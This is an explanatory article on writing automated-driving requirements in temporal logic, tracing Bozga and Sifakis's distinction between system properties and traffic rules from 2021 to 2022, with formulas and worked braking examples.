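# System Properties and Traffic Rules in Formal Specifications of Automated Driving

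## How driving requirements are written in logic

Makers of automated vehicles need to define acceptable driving in a form that a computer can check. Ordinary language is too imprecise for this, so researchers have translated parts of road law and engineering practice into formal logic, in which each requirement becomes a formula that is true or false of a given drive.

Article 13 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, requires a driver to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. Article 18 requires a driver at an ordinary intersection to give way to vehicles approaching from the right, in countries that drive on the right. Both requirements are law in much of the world. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) lists keeping a safe following distance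 among "system properties", which relate speeds and distances, and giving way to the right among "traffic rules", which usually depend on the driving context. The paper adds that the difference between the two categories is "not clear-cut".

### States, runs and predicates

A formula about driving is true or false of a run, which is a sequence of snapshots of the traffic, called states. Bozga and Sifakis record each vehicle's position on the map, speed, lane, remaining route and time since it came to a standstill, along with each traffic light's position and colour. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) lay a grid over a highway and record only which cell each vehicle occupies. That is enough to express "in front of" or "to the left of", and it makes the search through possible manoeuvres much faster, but it leaves precise coordinates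 to a later stage of planning.

Many authors specify or judge the behaviour of a single vehicle, called the ego vehicle. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys only work of this kind. It covers the ego vehicle as a whole, leaving out its software modules and multi-vehicle network problems such as traffic-light control. Bozga and Sifakis instead write their formulas for every vehicle on the map, without giving the ego vehicle special status.

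The smallest building block of a formula is a predicate, a statement about one state that is true or false, such as "the ego vehicle is slower than 30 miles per hour", "the ego vehicle is at the junction entrance" or "traffic is dense". Some predicates need only a measurement, while others first require a decision about what they mean. When Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, they found no figure for dense traffic that an automated vehicle could use, so they defined traffic as dense when a set number of other vehicles were within a set distance. Following earlier work on overtaking, they separate codification, which turns the legal sentence into a formula, from concretization, which fixes what each predicate in the formula means.

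Of the two opening requirements, the gap is easier to codify because it is one inequality that must always hold. It is still hard to concretize, since someone has to decide how sharply each vehicle can brake on the current road surface. Priority from the right needs more logic because it involves two vehicles, the layout of a junction and an order of events.

### Temporal operators

A predicate concerns a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that connect moments:

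- "Always φ", written □φ, is true if φ holds now and at every later state.
- "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is true if φ holds now or at some later state.
- "Next φ" is true if φ holds at the state that follows this one.
- "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, is true if ψ holds now or at some later state and φ holds at every state before that.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define "eventually" and "always". "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not (eventually not φ)".

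Mehdipour and colleagues give a short example, which in slightly plainer notation is:

□ (pedestrian on road → (ego slows down U pedestrian on pavement))

The formula requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the ego vehicle keeps slowing down until she is on the pavement. "Until" also requires her to reach the pavement eventually, so if she stands in the road forever, the formula is false whatever the car does.

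In the same notation the gap requirement is an "always" in front of an inequality: whenever one vehicle is behind another in roughly the same lane, the distance between them is at least the safe distance. Priority from the right, as Bozga and Sifakis write it for a junction with stop signs on every approach, comes out roughly as:

□ (two cars have waited equally long at their entrances, one to the right of the other → (the left-hand car stays at its entrance U the right-hand car is in the junction))

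This formula has the same quirk as the one about the pedestrian. If the right-hand car breaks down at the line, the formula is false even though the other driver waited as the rule requires. None of the twelve listed formulas uses "next", probably because its meaning depends on how much time passes between consecutive states.

Plain temporal logic can express only the order of events. Two common extensions, metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, add clock time, so an engineer can require a car to stop within five seconds. Both can also measure by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. For example, a car that reaches a top speed of 47 km/h meets a 50 km/h limit with a margin of 3 km/h. Mehdipour and colleagues found that signal temporal logic is the preferred choice for traffic rules, largely because these margins let engineers treat compliance as an optimisation problem.

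Engineers use a finished formula for monitoring, formal verification and control synthesis. Monitoring checks one run against the formula, either while the vehicle is driving or afterwards from a recording. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, compare this to a driving examiner watching for violations. Formal verification proves a design correct by showing that every run a model of the vehicle and its surroundings can produce satisfies the formula. Control synthesis computes a controller whose runs satisfy the formula, usually while keeping energy use, travel time or a similar quantity low.

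### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements on runs into two basic types. A safety property, such as "never touch another vehicle", requires that something unwanted never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property, such as "eventually arrive", requires that something wanted eventually happens. No finite stretch of driving can violate it, because the wanted event might still happen. Many practical specifications combine the two, for example by requiring a vehicle to get from A to B while avoiding every obstacle.

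A monitor can report a safety violation as soon as it occurs, but for "eventually arrive" it can only report that the car has not arrived yet. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property in the formal sense. A run that passes the ten-minute mark without arriving, for example, can no longer satisfy "arrive within ten minutes". Most of the papers that Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed specify only safety properties, and every paper in their survey that carries out formal verification does so for safety specifications.

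In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "road safety", "safety" means avoiding collisions and injury, but the formal term does not refer to either. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the requirement "Stay in lane for all times". It is a safety specification because leaving the lane even once violates it. It would be absurd as a road safety requirement, since a driver preparing for a left turn may well have to change lanes.

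The mismatch runs the other way too. Sogokon and colleagues note that requirements which industry regards as safety-critical can include reaching a desired state eventually, or settling down after a disturbance. Road law has an example of its own. Under Article 19 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the driver of a vehicle that has been forced to stop on a level crossing must try to move it off the track. Few duties in the treaty have more to do with staying alive, and the natural way to write this one is with "eventually": the vehicle is at some point clear of the rails. (A careful engineer would add a deadline.)

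The list in Bozga and Sifakis gives some support to the idea that system properties are safety properties and traffic rules are liveness properties. Their three system properties all require something to hold always, and none requires anything to happen eventually. Of their nine numbered traffic rules, five contain "eventually", such as the rule that a car approaching a green light eventually enters the junction, and three more contain "until".

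The match fails when more requirements are added to the list. The Vienna Convention's ban on overtaking on the right is clearly a traffic rule. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, write it as a forbidden sequence in which, outside congested traffic, the ego vehicle is first behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. Once a run completes the sequence, nothing later can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property. A speed limit is also a traffic rule and a safety property. Conversely, an engineer may require that the vehicle eventually return to the middle of its lane after a gust of wind. This is a system property, because it concerns only motion and distance, and it is also a liveness property.

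The formula for priority from the right combines a safety property, that the left-hand car does not enter before the right-hand one, with a liveness property, that the right-hand car eventually enters. An engineer who thinks it unfair to blame the waiting driver when the other car breaks down can drop the liveness property. This leaves only a safety property, like the gap requirement, so the distinction between safety and liveness does not explain how the two requirements differ.

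### Where traffic rules come from

Most requirements for road traffic are based on written law. The *Convention on Road Traffic* dates from 1968 and came into force in 1977. Member states' rules of the road must conform in substance to its second chapter, though states may add rules and omit provisions for situations that do not arise on their territory. Drivers must follow the national code, which in Germany is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013). It contains both opening requirements. Section 4 requires drivers, as a rule, to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. Section 8 gives priority to vehicles coming from the right, unless signs regulate priority or the vehicle is coming out of a farm or forest track.

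National codes differ more on some rules than on others. The treaty requires drivers in every member state to keep a distance, but it requires priority from the right only in states that drive on the right. The other states may set their own priority rules at intersections. Some national rules have no counterpart in the treaty. Esterle and colleagues give the example of the German zipper merge, in which vehicles from a lane that ends join the continuing lane one by one, in turn.

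The German code and the Convention do not define every term they use, so court rulings help establish what some terms mean. Esterle and colleagues found no explicit definition of overtaking in either text. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back, but German courts have held that passing is enough. The choice of definition changes which runs count as overtaking. A driver who stays in the left lane and passes a slower car has overtaken it only under the courts' definition. The code also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Court rulings put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. Legal commentaries, which go through a code section by section and collect such rulings, can also help clarify vague terms.

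Mehdipour and colleagues use "rules of the road" to mean traffic laws as well as informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving. Their examples include keeping clear of the vehicle ahead, yielding, and stopping at red lights. They mention a limit on acceleration separately, as a constraint on the controls. Bozga and Sifakis instead group the acceleration limit with keeping clear of the vehicle ahead, and place yielding in a different category. Neither group discusses the other's division.

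Researchers have formalised only parts of this material, starting with following and overtaking. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reviews earlier work and lists a safe-distance rule from the Vienna Convention, three overtaking rules from the German code, the overtaking rules of Queensland, and only one project that dealt with junctions. Junctions have since had more attention. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that a group that had formalised German motorway rules later wrote right-of-way and traffic-light rules for urban intersections in metric temporal logic.

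Priority at junctions is also where the legal wording differs most from the everyday version. Article 1 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* defines giving way as not continuing or resuming a manoeuvre if doing so might force other drivers to change direction or speed abruptly. A driver who crosses well ahead of a distant car from the right, without making it brake hard, has therefore given way, even though the everyday rule "let the car on your right go first" would have required waiting. Bozga and Sifakis's formula uses the order of entry, which is a fair substitute because the formula covers only cars that have waited equally long at the junction. A formula for moving traffic would need distances, speeds and a threshold for "abruptly", much the same terms as the gap requirement.

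## The distinction as Bozga and Sifakis drew it in 2021

Bozga and Sifakis, computer scientists at the VERIMAG laboratory in Grenoble, introduced the categories of system properties and traffic rules to organise a list of examples. They spend most of their paper building a logic for describing road maps and the vehicles that move on them. To show what the logic can express, they briefly explain the difference between the two categories and then write twelve numbered requirements in the logic, three as system properties and nine as traffic rules.

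System properties relate speeds and distances, taking into account how vehicles accelerate and brake. The examples are keeping a safe distance and limiting acceleration and deceleration. Traffic rules are "higher-level" requirements that usually depend on context and are meant to make traffic safer and more efficient. They include obligations, such as yielding at a junction, and advice on how to drive sensibly where congestion, an accident or road works disrupt traffic.

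Bozga and Sifakis say the distinction is not clear-cut but is implicit in many works. They name none, though examples are easy to find. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking "safety rules", such as a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead, and reviews work on formalising traffic laws as a related line of research. It does not explain how a safety rule differs from a traffic law. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) comes closer to a definition. Its catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, written at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, separates safety (gaps, collision avoidance, limits on acceleration) from compliance (signals, speed limits, right of way, and unwritten norms such as courtesy), with comfort and efficiency as two further categories. All four apply to every behaviour at once, so changing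 lanes, for example, has both a safety side and a compliance side.

### Maps, vehicles and formulas

The 2021 framework represents a map as a graph. Each edge is a stretch of road with a length and, where it matters, a shape. The vertices are the points where these stretches meet. A road is a chain of edges without forks or merges, and junctions are the parts of the graph that connect roads. Vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights have positions on the graph.

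A formula can combine statements about the map ("this entrance is to the right of that one"), statements about the vehicles ("both have waited equally long") and statements that place a vehicle on the map ("the car is at this entrance"). The predicate "c meets(d) o" is true if the object o lies on vehicle c's route, at distance d ahead. The object can be another vehicle, a sign or a light. The symbol ∧ means "and".

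### The three system properties

The requirement to keep a safe distance is, in slightly simplified notation:

□ (c₁ meets(d) c₂ ∧ |lane(c₁) − lane(c₂)| < 1 → d ≥ safe-dist(c₁, c₂))

The lane condition extends the gap requirement to vehicles that only partly share a lane, as during overtaking. The function safe-dist gives the shortest distance that allows c₁ to brake safely, based on the speeds of both vehicles and how hard c₁ can brake.

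The second system property makes vehicles slow down before a stop sign:

□ (c meets(d) stop sign → d ≥ safe-dist(c, stop sign))

This is the same inequality with a stationary object in place of the vehicle ahead, so the safe distance is the braking distance. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that is 22.5 metres. As the car approaches the sign, the permitted speed falls to 10 m/s at 10 metres, 5 m/s at 2.5 metres, and zero at the sign. A car that satisfies the formula therefore stops at the sign, although the formula contains no predicate for stopping.

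The third limits the centrifugal force on curves:

□ (c is on an arc of radius r → weight(c) · speed(c)² / r ≤ C)

"Weight" has to mean mass here, since mass times speed squared over radius is a force, and C is a fixed threshold. A 1,500 kg car driving at 15 m/s through a curve with a radius of 50 metres has a lateral acceleration of 15²/50 = 4.5 m/s², so the force is 6,750 newtons. If C is 4,500 newtons, the car is going too fast. Its lateral acceleration may not exceed 4,500/1,500 = 3 m/s², so its maximum speed on this curve is √(3 × 50), or about 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). On a curve with a radius of 200 metres, the same threshold allows 24.5 m/s (88 km/h), and on a straight road the formula imposes no limit.

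With a single C for all vehicles, a 15-tonne lorry would have to creep around the 50-metre curve at less than 4 m/s. In practice an engineer would choose C for each vehicle or limit the acceleration instead of the force.

### The nine traffic rules

Five of the traffic rules concern all-way stops, junctions common in North America where every approach has a stop sign. Two concern roundabouts and two concern traffic lights. For the seven rules on stops and roundabouts, Bozga and Sifakis quote plain English sentences for drivers and then translate them. They quote no such sentences for the two traffic light rules or the system properties.

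At an all-way stop, a driver lets cars that are already there go first. If two cars arrive together, the one on the right has priority. If they come from opposite sides, a car going straight has priority over one that is turning, and a car turning right has priority over one turning left. The formulas express priority through the order in which cars leave their entrances, as in the formula for priority from the right, and have no separate symbol for it.

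The roundabout rules come from the driver guidance of WSDOT, the transport department of Washington State. It instructs drivers to look to their left as they near the entrance and to yield to traffic already in the roundabout. In the logic this becomes:

□ (c at the entrance → (c at the entrance U no vehicle in the roundabout is within d_left of reaching c))

The car stays at the entrance until there is a large enough gap, with the minimum size set by the constant d_left. The formula omits looking to the left because the logic can describe where vehicles are but not where a driver looks. Under a companion rule, a driver who finds the roundabout empty may enter without yielding. The formula for that rule requires the car to enter eventually, although the rule only permits it to.

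For junctions with traffic lights the two rules are:

□ (c meets(d) light ∧ d ≤ d_min → d ≥ safe-dist(c, light))

□ (c meets(d) light at a junction entrance ∧ d ≤ d_min ∧ the light is green → ◇ c in the junction)

A car that comes within a set distance of a light must be able to stop before it, and a car that comes within that distance of a green light eventually enters the junction.

None of the nine rules deals with congestion, accidents or road works, so the part of the definition about advice in disrupted traffic has no corresponding formula. It is hard to guess what such a formula would look like, because a driver may reasonably ignore advice, but a run in which the driver did so would violate the formula.

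### Testing the vocabulary

The definitions suggest two ways to tell system properties from traffic rules. The first is by vocabulary, since system properties use speeds, distances and forces, while traffic rules use signs, lights and priorities. The second is by context, since system properties hold on every road, while traffic rules hold at a particular kind of place. The table shows both tests applied to the twelve formulas.

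| Requirement | Category in 2021 | Sign or light in the formula | Limits speed | Junction in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | System property | No | Yes | No |
| Slow down before a stop sign | System property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bound the centrifugal force | System property | No | Yes | No |
| Enter an empty all-way stop | Traffic rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Let cars already there go first | Traffic rule | Yes | No | Yes |
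| Priority from the right | Traffic rule | No | No | Yes |
| Opposite cars, at least one going straight | Traffic rule | No | No | Yes |
| Opposite cars, right turn before left turn | Traffic rule | No | No | Yes |
| Yield at a roundabout | Traffic rule | No | No | Yes |
| Enter a roundabout when there is a gap | Traffic rule | No | No | Yes |
| Slow down before a traffic light | Traffic rule | Yes | Yes | No |
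| Enter on green | Traffic rule | Yes | No | Yes |

Signs, lights and distances do not distinguish the system properties from the traffic rules. One of the system properties contains a stop sign, and five of the nine traffic rules contain neither a sign nor a light. Five of the traffic rules compare a distance with a threshold.

The criterion works much better when narrowed to what a formula requires, leaving out the conditions under which the formula applies. All three system properties limit speed, either directly or through the braking distance. Eight of the nine traffic rules concern a vehicle's position, requiring it to wait at the entrance, stay out of the junction or eventually enter it. The ninth requires a vehicle to slow down before a traffic light.

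This success is partly due to the choice of examples, because Bozga and Sifakis's list happens not to include a speed limit. The narrower criterion would make "Do not exceed 50 km/h" a system property, since it limits only speed, but most people would readily call it a traffic rule.

### Testing the context

Bozga and Sifakis seem to have distinguished system properties from traffic rules mainly by context. They introduce the system properties as general, applying to any type of road or junction, and say that they concentrate on traffic rules because these are sensitive to context.

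But every formula on the list applies only under some condition. The safe-distance formula doesn't constrain a car with an empty road ahead, and the curve formula doesn't constrain a car on a straight road. Conversely, any rule for a particular junction can be rewritten as a rule for the whole map. "At an all-way stop, if two cars arrive together, the left-hand one waits" is logically equivalent to "everywhere, if two cars arrive together and the place is an all-way stop, the left-hand one waits". The junction formulas in the paper already have this form, in which a description of the junction implies the requirement. Logic alone therefore cannot determine which conditions count as context and which are ordinary details of the traffic.

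One reasonable test is to count a requirement as context-dependent if its formula refers to a junction. By that test, the last column of the table agrees with the classification for eleven of the twelve requirements. The exception is again the requirement to slow down before a traffic light, which is listed under junctions with lights although its formula refers only to a vehicle and a light. The formula would also apply to a light at a pedestrian crossing away from any junction.

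Choosing junctions is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. The shape of a road is also part of the map, and the curve formula depends closely on it. The car in the example may drive at 44 km/h on one curve and 88 km/h on another. Priority from the right requires far less map information, only which entrance lies to the right of which. If "context" means the surroundings in general, the centrifugal bound is one of the most context-dependent requirements on the list.

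A defender of the criterion can reply that the curve formula is the same everywhere and only the result of applying it varies. This distinction is fair, and an example from Labzhaniia and colleagues illustrates it. Their rule, which has no clause about branches or junctions, requires that the ego vehicle always be more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle in front. In their test case, the ego vehicle drives at 5 m/s towards the end of a lane that splits in two. A car in the left branch is also moving at 5 m/s, so the gap to it stays constant. A car in the right branch is moving at 2 m/s, with a gap of 5.5 metres between the bumpers. This gap shrinks by 3 metres every second and would close after about 1.8 seconds, so turning right violates the rule and turning left does not.

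The reply keeps the centrifugal bound as a system property, but slowing down before a stop sign is also the same everywhere, in the sense that it applies wherever there is a stop sign. So is priority from the right, wherever its conditions hold. To keep priority from the right among the traffic rules, the defender must hold that an arc is an ordinary feature of roads and a junction is a special one. Engineers who work on motorways might agree, but this is less obvious in a city centre, where there is a junction every hundred metres.

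Traffic law also contains rules that apply on every road. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that checks a large language model's driving decisions against formalised German traffic rules. It divides these into general rules and rules for particular roads or situations, such as motorways and intersections. Its example of a general rule is the duty to keep a safe distance, which Bozga and Sifakis put first among the system properties. Their definition allows for this overlap, since traffic rules only "usually" depend on context. As a result, the context criterion cannot determine whether a requirement that holds everywhere is a traffic rule or a system property.

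### Stop signs and traffic lights

Slowing down before a traffic light fails both tests. Its formula differs from the one for slowing down before a stop sign only in the object ahead and in an extra condition, d ≤ d_min, which makes the requirement apply only when the car is close to the light.

That condition changes very little, because it only postpones the violation unless the car turns off first. Suppose d_min is 30 metres and a car is 35 metres from a light at 20 m/s. With a braking rate of 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. If the light were a stop sign, the car would already be in violation, but the formula for lights does not apply yet. Under full braking, each metre travelled reduces both the distance to the light and the distance needed to stop by one metre. When the car is 30 metres from the light, it therefore still needs 35 metres to stop, which violates the formula for lights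 too.

The formula for traffic lights does not mention colour. If it did, one could justify separating lights from stop signs, because whether a car has to stop at a light depends on a convention about red and green, whereas a stop sign always requires a stop. As written, the formula requires a car to be able to stop at the light however close it gets, so the permitted speed falls towards zero even when the light is green, as it would at a stop sign. This is surely an oversight. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2022) apply the rule to red lights only, and by then they also list safe distance and braking for a stop sign as traffic rules.

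The 2021 classification was most likely an editorial choice, since traffic lights had their own heading and a rule about approaching them fitted naturally under it. The choice still affects the paper's proposal to estimate how risky a traffic situation is partly by counting the traffic rules that apply in it, so that test engineers can look for situations with many active rules. This count includes a car's duty to brake for a traffic light but not its duty to brake for a stop sign.

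Shinde and colleagues also separate stop signs from traffic signals, but the other way round. Their catalogue treats obeying a stop sign as mainly a matter of compliance, and obeying a traffic signal as a matter of both compliance and safety. They describe the catalogue as illustrative and do not give a reason for the difference. It is hard to think of a good one, because a car that runs either a stop sign or a red light can hit crossing traffic. Since the two groups separate the pair in opposite ways, it probably should not be separated.

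### A difference of level

The best defence of the distinction is that traffic rules and system properties describe driving at different levels. Traffic rules, at the upper level, determine who goes where and in what order. System properties, at the lower level, determine how a vehicle must move to do this without losing control or hitting anything. For example, "wait at the line until the light is green" is a traffic rule, while "be slow enough to stop at the line" is a system property. On this reading, a sign or a light can appear at both levels. In the two formulas for slowing down, it only marks where the car must be able to stop, so both are system properties.

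*Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li and Wang, 2023), a follow-up that Sifakis co-wrote, gives this reading some support. Li and Wang distinguish goals by time scale. Short-term goals, such as keeping a distance from obstacles, require a detailed model of the vehicle's immediate surroundings, built in real time from sensor data. Medium-term goals, such as overtaking or crossing a junction, also require stored knowledge of the road beyond what the vehicle can see. Long-term goals include reaching the destination and saving fuel. System properties fit the short-term goals and most traffic rules fit the medium-term ones, although Li and Wang do not make this connection.

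In the 2021 framework, traffic rules often require a more detailed map than other requirements do, even though they are called "higher-level". A map that records only the lengths of roads is enough for requirements that depend on the distances between vehicles. Determining which car is on the right, or which is turning left, also requires the shapes of the roads. Traffic rules are higher-level in that they leave out the physics of the vehicle. If rain cuts a car's braking rate from 5 to 2.5 m/s², its braking distance from 15 m/s doubles from 22.5 to 45 metres, and it has to start slowing down earlier for a stop sign, a red light or a queue, but the order in which cars cross an all-way stop remains the same.

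On this view, the distinction can also be one of degree. Priority between stationary cars involves almost no physics, while the centrifugal bound is almost entirely physics. Yielding at a roundabout lies between them. Its formula compares a distance with the constant d_left, but whether a gap of, say, 30 metres is large enough depends on how fast the other car is approaching and how quickly one's own car can accelerate. Bozga and Sifakis keep physics out of the rule by fixing d_left in advance. If an engineer calculated d_left from the speeds of the two cars, the rule would contain a system property.

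The levels are useful for testing, as Li and Wang show. They observe that most traffic rules depend on how the vehicles' routes relate to each other and not on the vehicles' speeds, so they can list the cases to test. At a junction of three roads, with one car at each entrance and two possible exits for each car, there are 2³ = 8 combinations of routes. Some of these are rotations of one another, which leaves four distinct cases. A junction of four roads has 3⁴ = 81 combinations before accounting for rotations. They then vary the cars' starting positions and speeds, but no car may start so fast that it cannot stop before the junction, which rules out excessive starting speed as the reason if a car enters out of turn.

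None of the six traffic rules in that study limits a vehicle's speed. The red-light rule is that a car waits at the entrance until the light turns green, unless it is turning right. Cars must still arrive slowly enough, but this requirement has moved from the list of rules to the test set-up, where the level reading would put it.

The two levels also need different data. LGSVL, the driving simulator that Li and Wang used, could report each vehicle's coordinates and speed, from which an engineer could also work out how sharply a car was turning. It did not provide junction types or the signs at each junction, so the researchers had to build a model of the map before they could check any priority rule.

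The terms were still not used consistently. Li and Wang introduce their six rules as "global system properties describing traffic rules", which makes every traffic rule a kind of system property. Their observation about speed covers only "most" traffic rules. It holds at junctions where cars stop and take turns, but a driver joining moving traffic has to judge whether an approaching car would need to brake, and the order of arrival is not enough to decide that.

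## Traffic rules as what a human driver can check

A year after drawing the distinction, Bozga and Sifakis describe traffic rules differently in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, as properties that human drivers can apply reliably. A driver knows only roughly how fast the car is moving, so a traffic rule should not depend on conditions that a well-instrumented computer could verify but a person would find hard to judge. Their example of an unsuitable condition is an accurate comparison of vehicle speeds. They prefer "topological" conditions, which concern what lies ahead on the route and which roads cross or join.

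The definition also restricts what a rule can require. Each rule is an implication whose condition the driver can easily check and whose conclusion limits something the driver controls, so the driver knows what to correct. An example is "If there is a stop sign ahead, be slow enough to stop at it." Bozga and Sifakis also mention a requirement that does not fit this form, that any two nearby vehicles should differ in speed by less than a fixed amount. Drivers would have to compare speeds accurately, and even then the requirement would not specify which of them should slow down or speed up. Bozga and Sifakis leave such joint obligations to future work.

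### Rules for the next moment

All the traffic rules in the 2022 paper share one form:

□ (φ → N ψ)

N is the operator "next", so whenever φ holds, ψ must hold one step later. φ may describe several vehicles, signs and the map, but ψ may limit the speed of only one vehicle, which takes the role of the ego vehicle. The limit is either a maximum speed or an inequality B(v) ≤ d, where B(v) is the braking distance and d is the distance to a point ahead. "Next" has a definite meaning because the whole system runs in cycles of fixed length.

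The 2021 formulas used "until" and "eventually" freely. Priority from the right, for example, required the left-hand car to stay at its entrance until the right-hand car was in the junction. The 2022 version requires only that if the ego vehicle and another car have waited equally long and the other car is at an entrance with higher priority, the ego vehicle's speed must be zero at the next step. This rule applies again at every step. Once the other car enters the junction, a second rule holds the ego vehicle at the line until the junction is clear.

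If the right-hand car breaks down at the line, the waiting driver now complies for as long as the breakdown lasts, whereas the older formula was false in this case. However, none of the new rules requires a car to move, so parked cars would satisfy all of them. The new list omits all five of the 2021 rules that contained "eventually", such as entering on green.

### What moved between 2021 and 2022

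The new list contains ten formulas.

| Traffic rule in 2022 | What the driver has to check first | Category in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | A vehicle is ahead on the route | System property |
| Brake before a stop sign | A stop sign is ahead | System property |
| Wait while another car crosses | The ego vehicle stands at the sign and another car is moving through the junction | Traffic rule |
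| Wait for a car that stopped earlier | The other car has waited longer | Traffic rule |
| Wait for the entrance with priority | Both cars have waited exactly as long | Traffic rule |
| Stay able to stop at a red light | The light is red and the ego vehicle can still stop | Traffic rule |
| Give way at a merge to a car that cannot stop | The ego vehicle can still stop and the other car cannot | Not listed |
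| Give way at a merge to the road with priority | For both cars, the braking distance exactly equals the distance to the merge | Not listed |
| Keep to the speed limit | Which road the ego vehicle is on | Not listed |
| Slow down for the next speed limit | Which road comes next | Not listed |

Two former system properties, the stop sign and the safe distance, are now traffic rules. The stop sign formula has hardly changed, but the safe distance formula is simpler and stricter. In 2021 the safe distance depended on the speeds of both vehicles. Now the gap must be at least the follower's braking distance, as if the vehicle ahead could stop instantly. The follower no longer needs to know the other vehicle's speed, which suits a definition of traffic rules based on what a driver can judge.

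The third system property, the bound on centrifugal force, does not appear in the new list. Limits on acceleration and braking, which were earlier used to illustrate system properties, are now fixed numbers in the vehicle's controller (2.5 and 3.4 m/s² in the paper's illustration). The term "system property" now also covers traffic rules, which Bozga and Sifakis introduce as "global system properties describing traffic rules". They do not comment on the reclassification.

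### Whether a rough judgement is enough

Five of the ten conditions in the table are easy to check. A driver can see a vehicle or a stop sign ahead, notice that another car is moving, and read a speed limit. The other five conditions compare waiting times or braking distances. Three of the five rules with easy conditions have a conclusion about braking distance, which grows with the square of speed and which no driver calculates on the road.

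A driver can follow a rule that requires a gap larger than the braking distance without knowing that distance, by leaving more room than it could plausibly be. Guidance for human drivers relies on this. Under rule 126 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, drivers should never get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance. For fast roads, the same rule gives an easier test, a gap of at least two seconds, which a driver can measure by watching the vehicle ahead pass a fixed point such as a sign.

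The two tests can give different results. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the braking distance and the two-second gap are both 40 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h). At 10 m/s, the braking distance is 10 metres and the two-second gap is 20 metres. At 30 m/s, the braking distance is 90 metres but the two-second gap is only 60 metres, so a driver who keeps an exact two-second gap still violates the 2022 formula.

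Drivers seem to favour constant time gaps. In the field study *Minimum and comfortable driving headways* (2001), researchers asked drivers to follow a car at the minimum safe distance at speeds between 50 and 100 km/h. The drivers left more distance as speed rose, keeping the time gap constant, and a significant portion of them left less time than they needed to react. They applied a consistent distance rule, but it differed from the one in the formula and was not always safe.

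Drivers also often misjudge their own speed, and *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* reports that they typically underestimate it when they come off a highway onto an urban road. A driver who believes the car is going 20 m/s when it is going 22 needs 48 metres to stop instead of 40. Drivers can correct this error by checking the speedometer and allow for other errors by leaving a generous margin, so it seems fair to count safe distance and braking before a stop sign as rules that people can apply.

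The merging rules are much harder to defend, because they depend on whether another driver can still stop. To check this, a driver has to judge the other car's speed, its distance from the merge and the quality of its brakes. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, people watching simulated traffic from the roadside could distinguish the speeds of approaching cars only when they differed by about 18 km/h. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop and a car doing 68 km/h needs 36. An observer who can barely tell these speeds apart is unlikely to know which car can stop within 25 metres.

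Drivers' habits may even lead them to choose the more dangerous gap. *How Sure is the Driver?* describes an experiment in which 17 drivers decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. For the same time to arrival, they were more likely to turn when the car was further away. But a car that is further away with the same time to arrival is faster, and so less able to stop. If a car is three seconds away and can brake at 5 m/s², then at 20 m/s it is 60 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop, while at 35 m/s it is 105 metres away and needs more than 122. Turning left across traffic differs from merging, but it requires much the same judgement about the other car.

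The exact equalities are a separate difficulty. The equality of waiting times is more reasonable than it looks, because the system counts waiting time in whole cycles, so two cars have waited equally long if they stopped in the same cycle. With the one-second cycle used in the paper's illustration, this is close to what drivers mean by arriving together. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the system would often register one car as first where two people at the junction saw a tie. The equality in the second merging rule has no everyday counterpart, since no driver can tell when two braking distances both exactly match the distance to a merge. Bozga and Sifakis probably wrote that rule with its later translation in mind, where the equality has a simple meaning.

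If the criterion is applied strictly, it excludes about half of the list it is meant to describe. If a driver's rough judgement counts as checking, it admits too much, including the centrifugal bound, since drivers slow down for bends by feel and The Highway Code lists bends among the hazards for which they should always reduce speed. No level of strictness produces the 2022 list or the 2021 categories.

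The requirement that the conclusion concern one driver excludes more. It excludes the rule about neighbouring cars' speeds, and it would also exclude the 2021 formula under which two opposite cars that are both going straight eventually enter the junction together. However, it separates individual duties from collective ones. Keeping a safe distance, stopping at a red light and slowing down for a bend are all individual duties, so the requirement cannot separate system properties from traffic rules in the earlier sense.

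### From speed rules to free space

The restricted form is meant to let Bozga and Sifakis turn a set of traffic rules into a system that obeys them, so that nobody has to search the finished system for violations. Their system consists of vehicles and a central coordinating program, the Runtime, which has the map and the position and speed of every vehicle. In each cycle, the Runtime assigns every vehicle a free space, a length f of its route on which it may move. The vehicle then chooses its speed, drives for one cycle and reports its new state.

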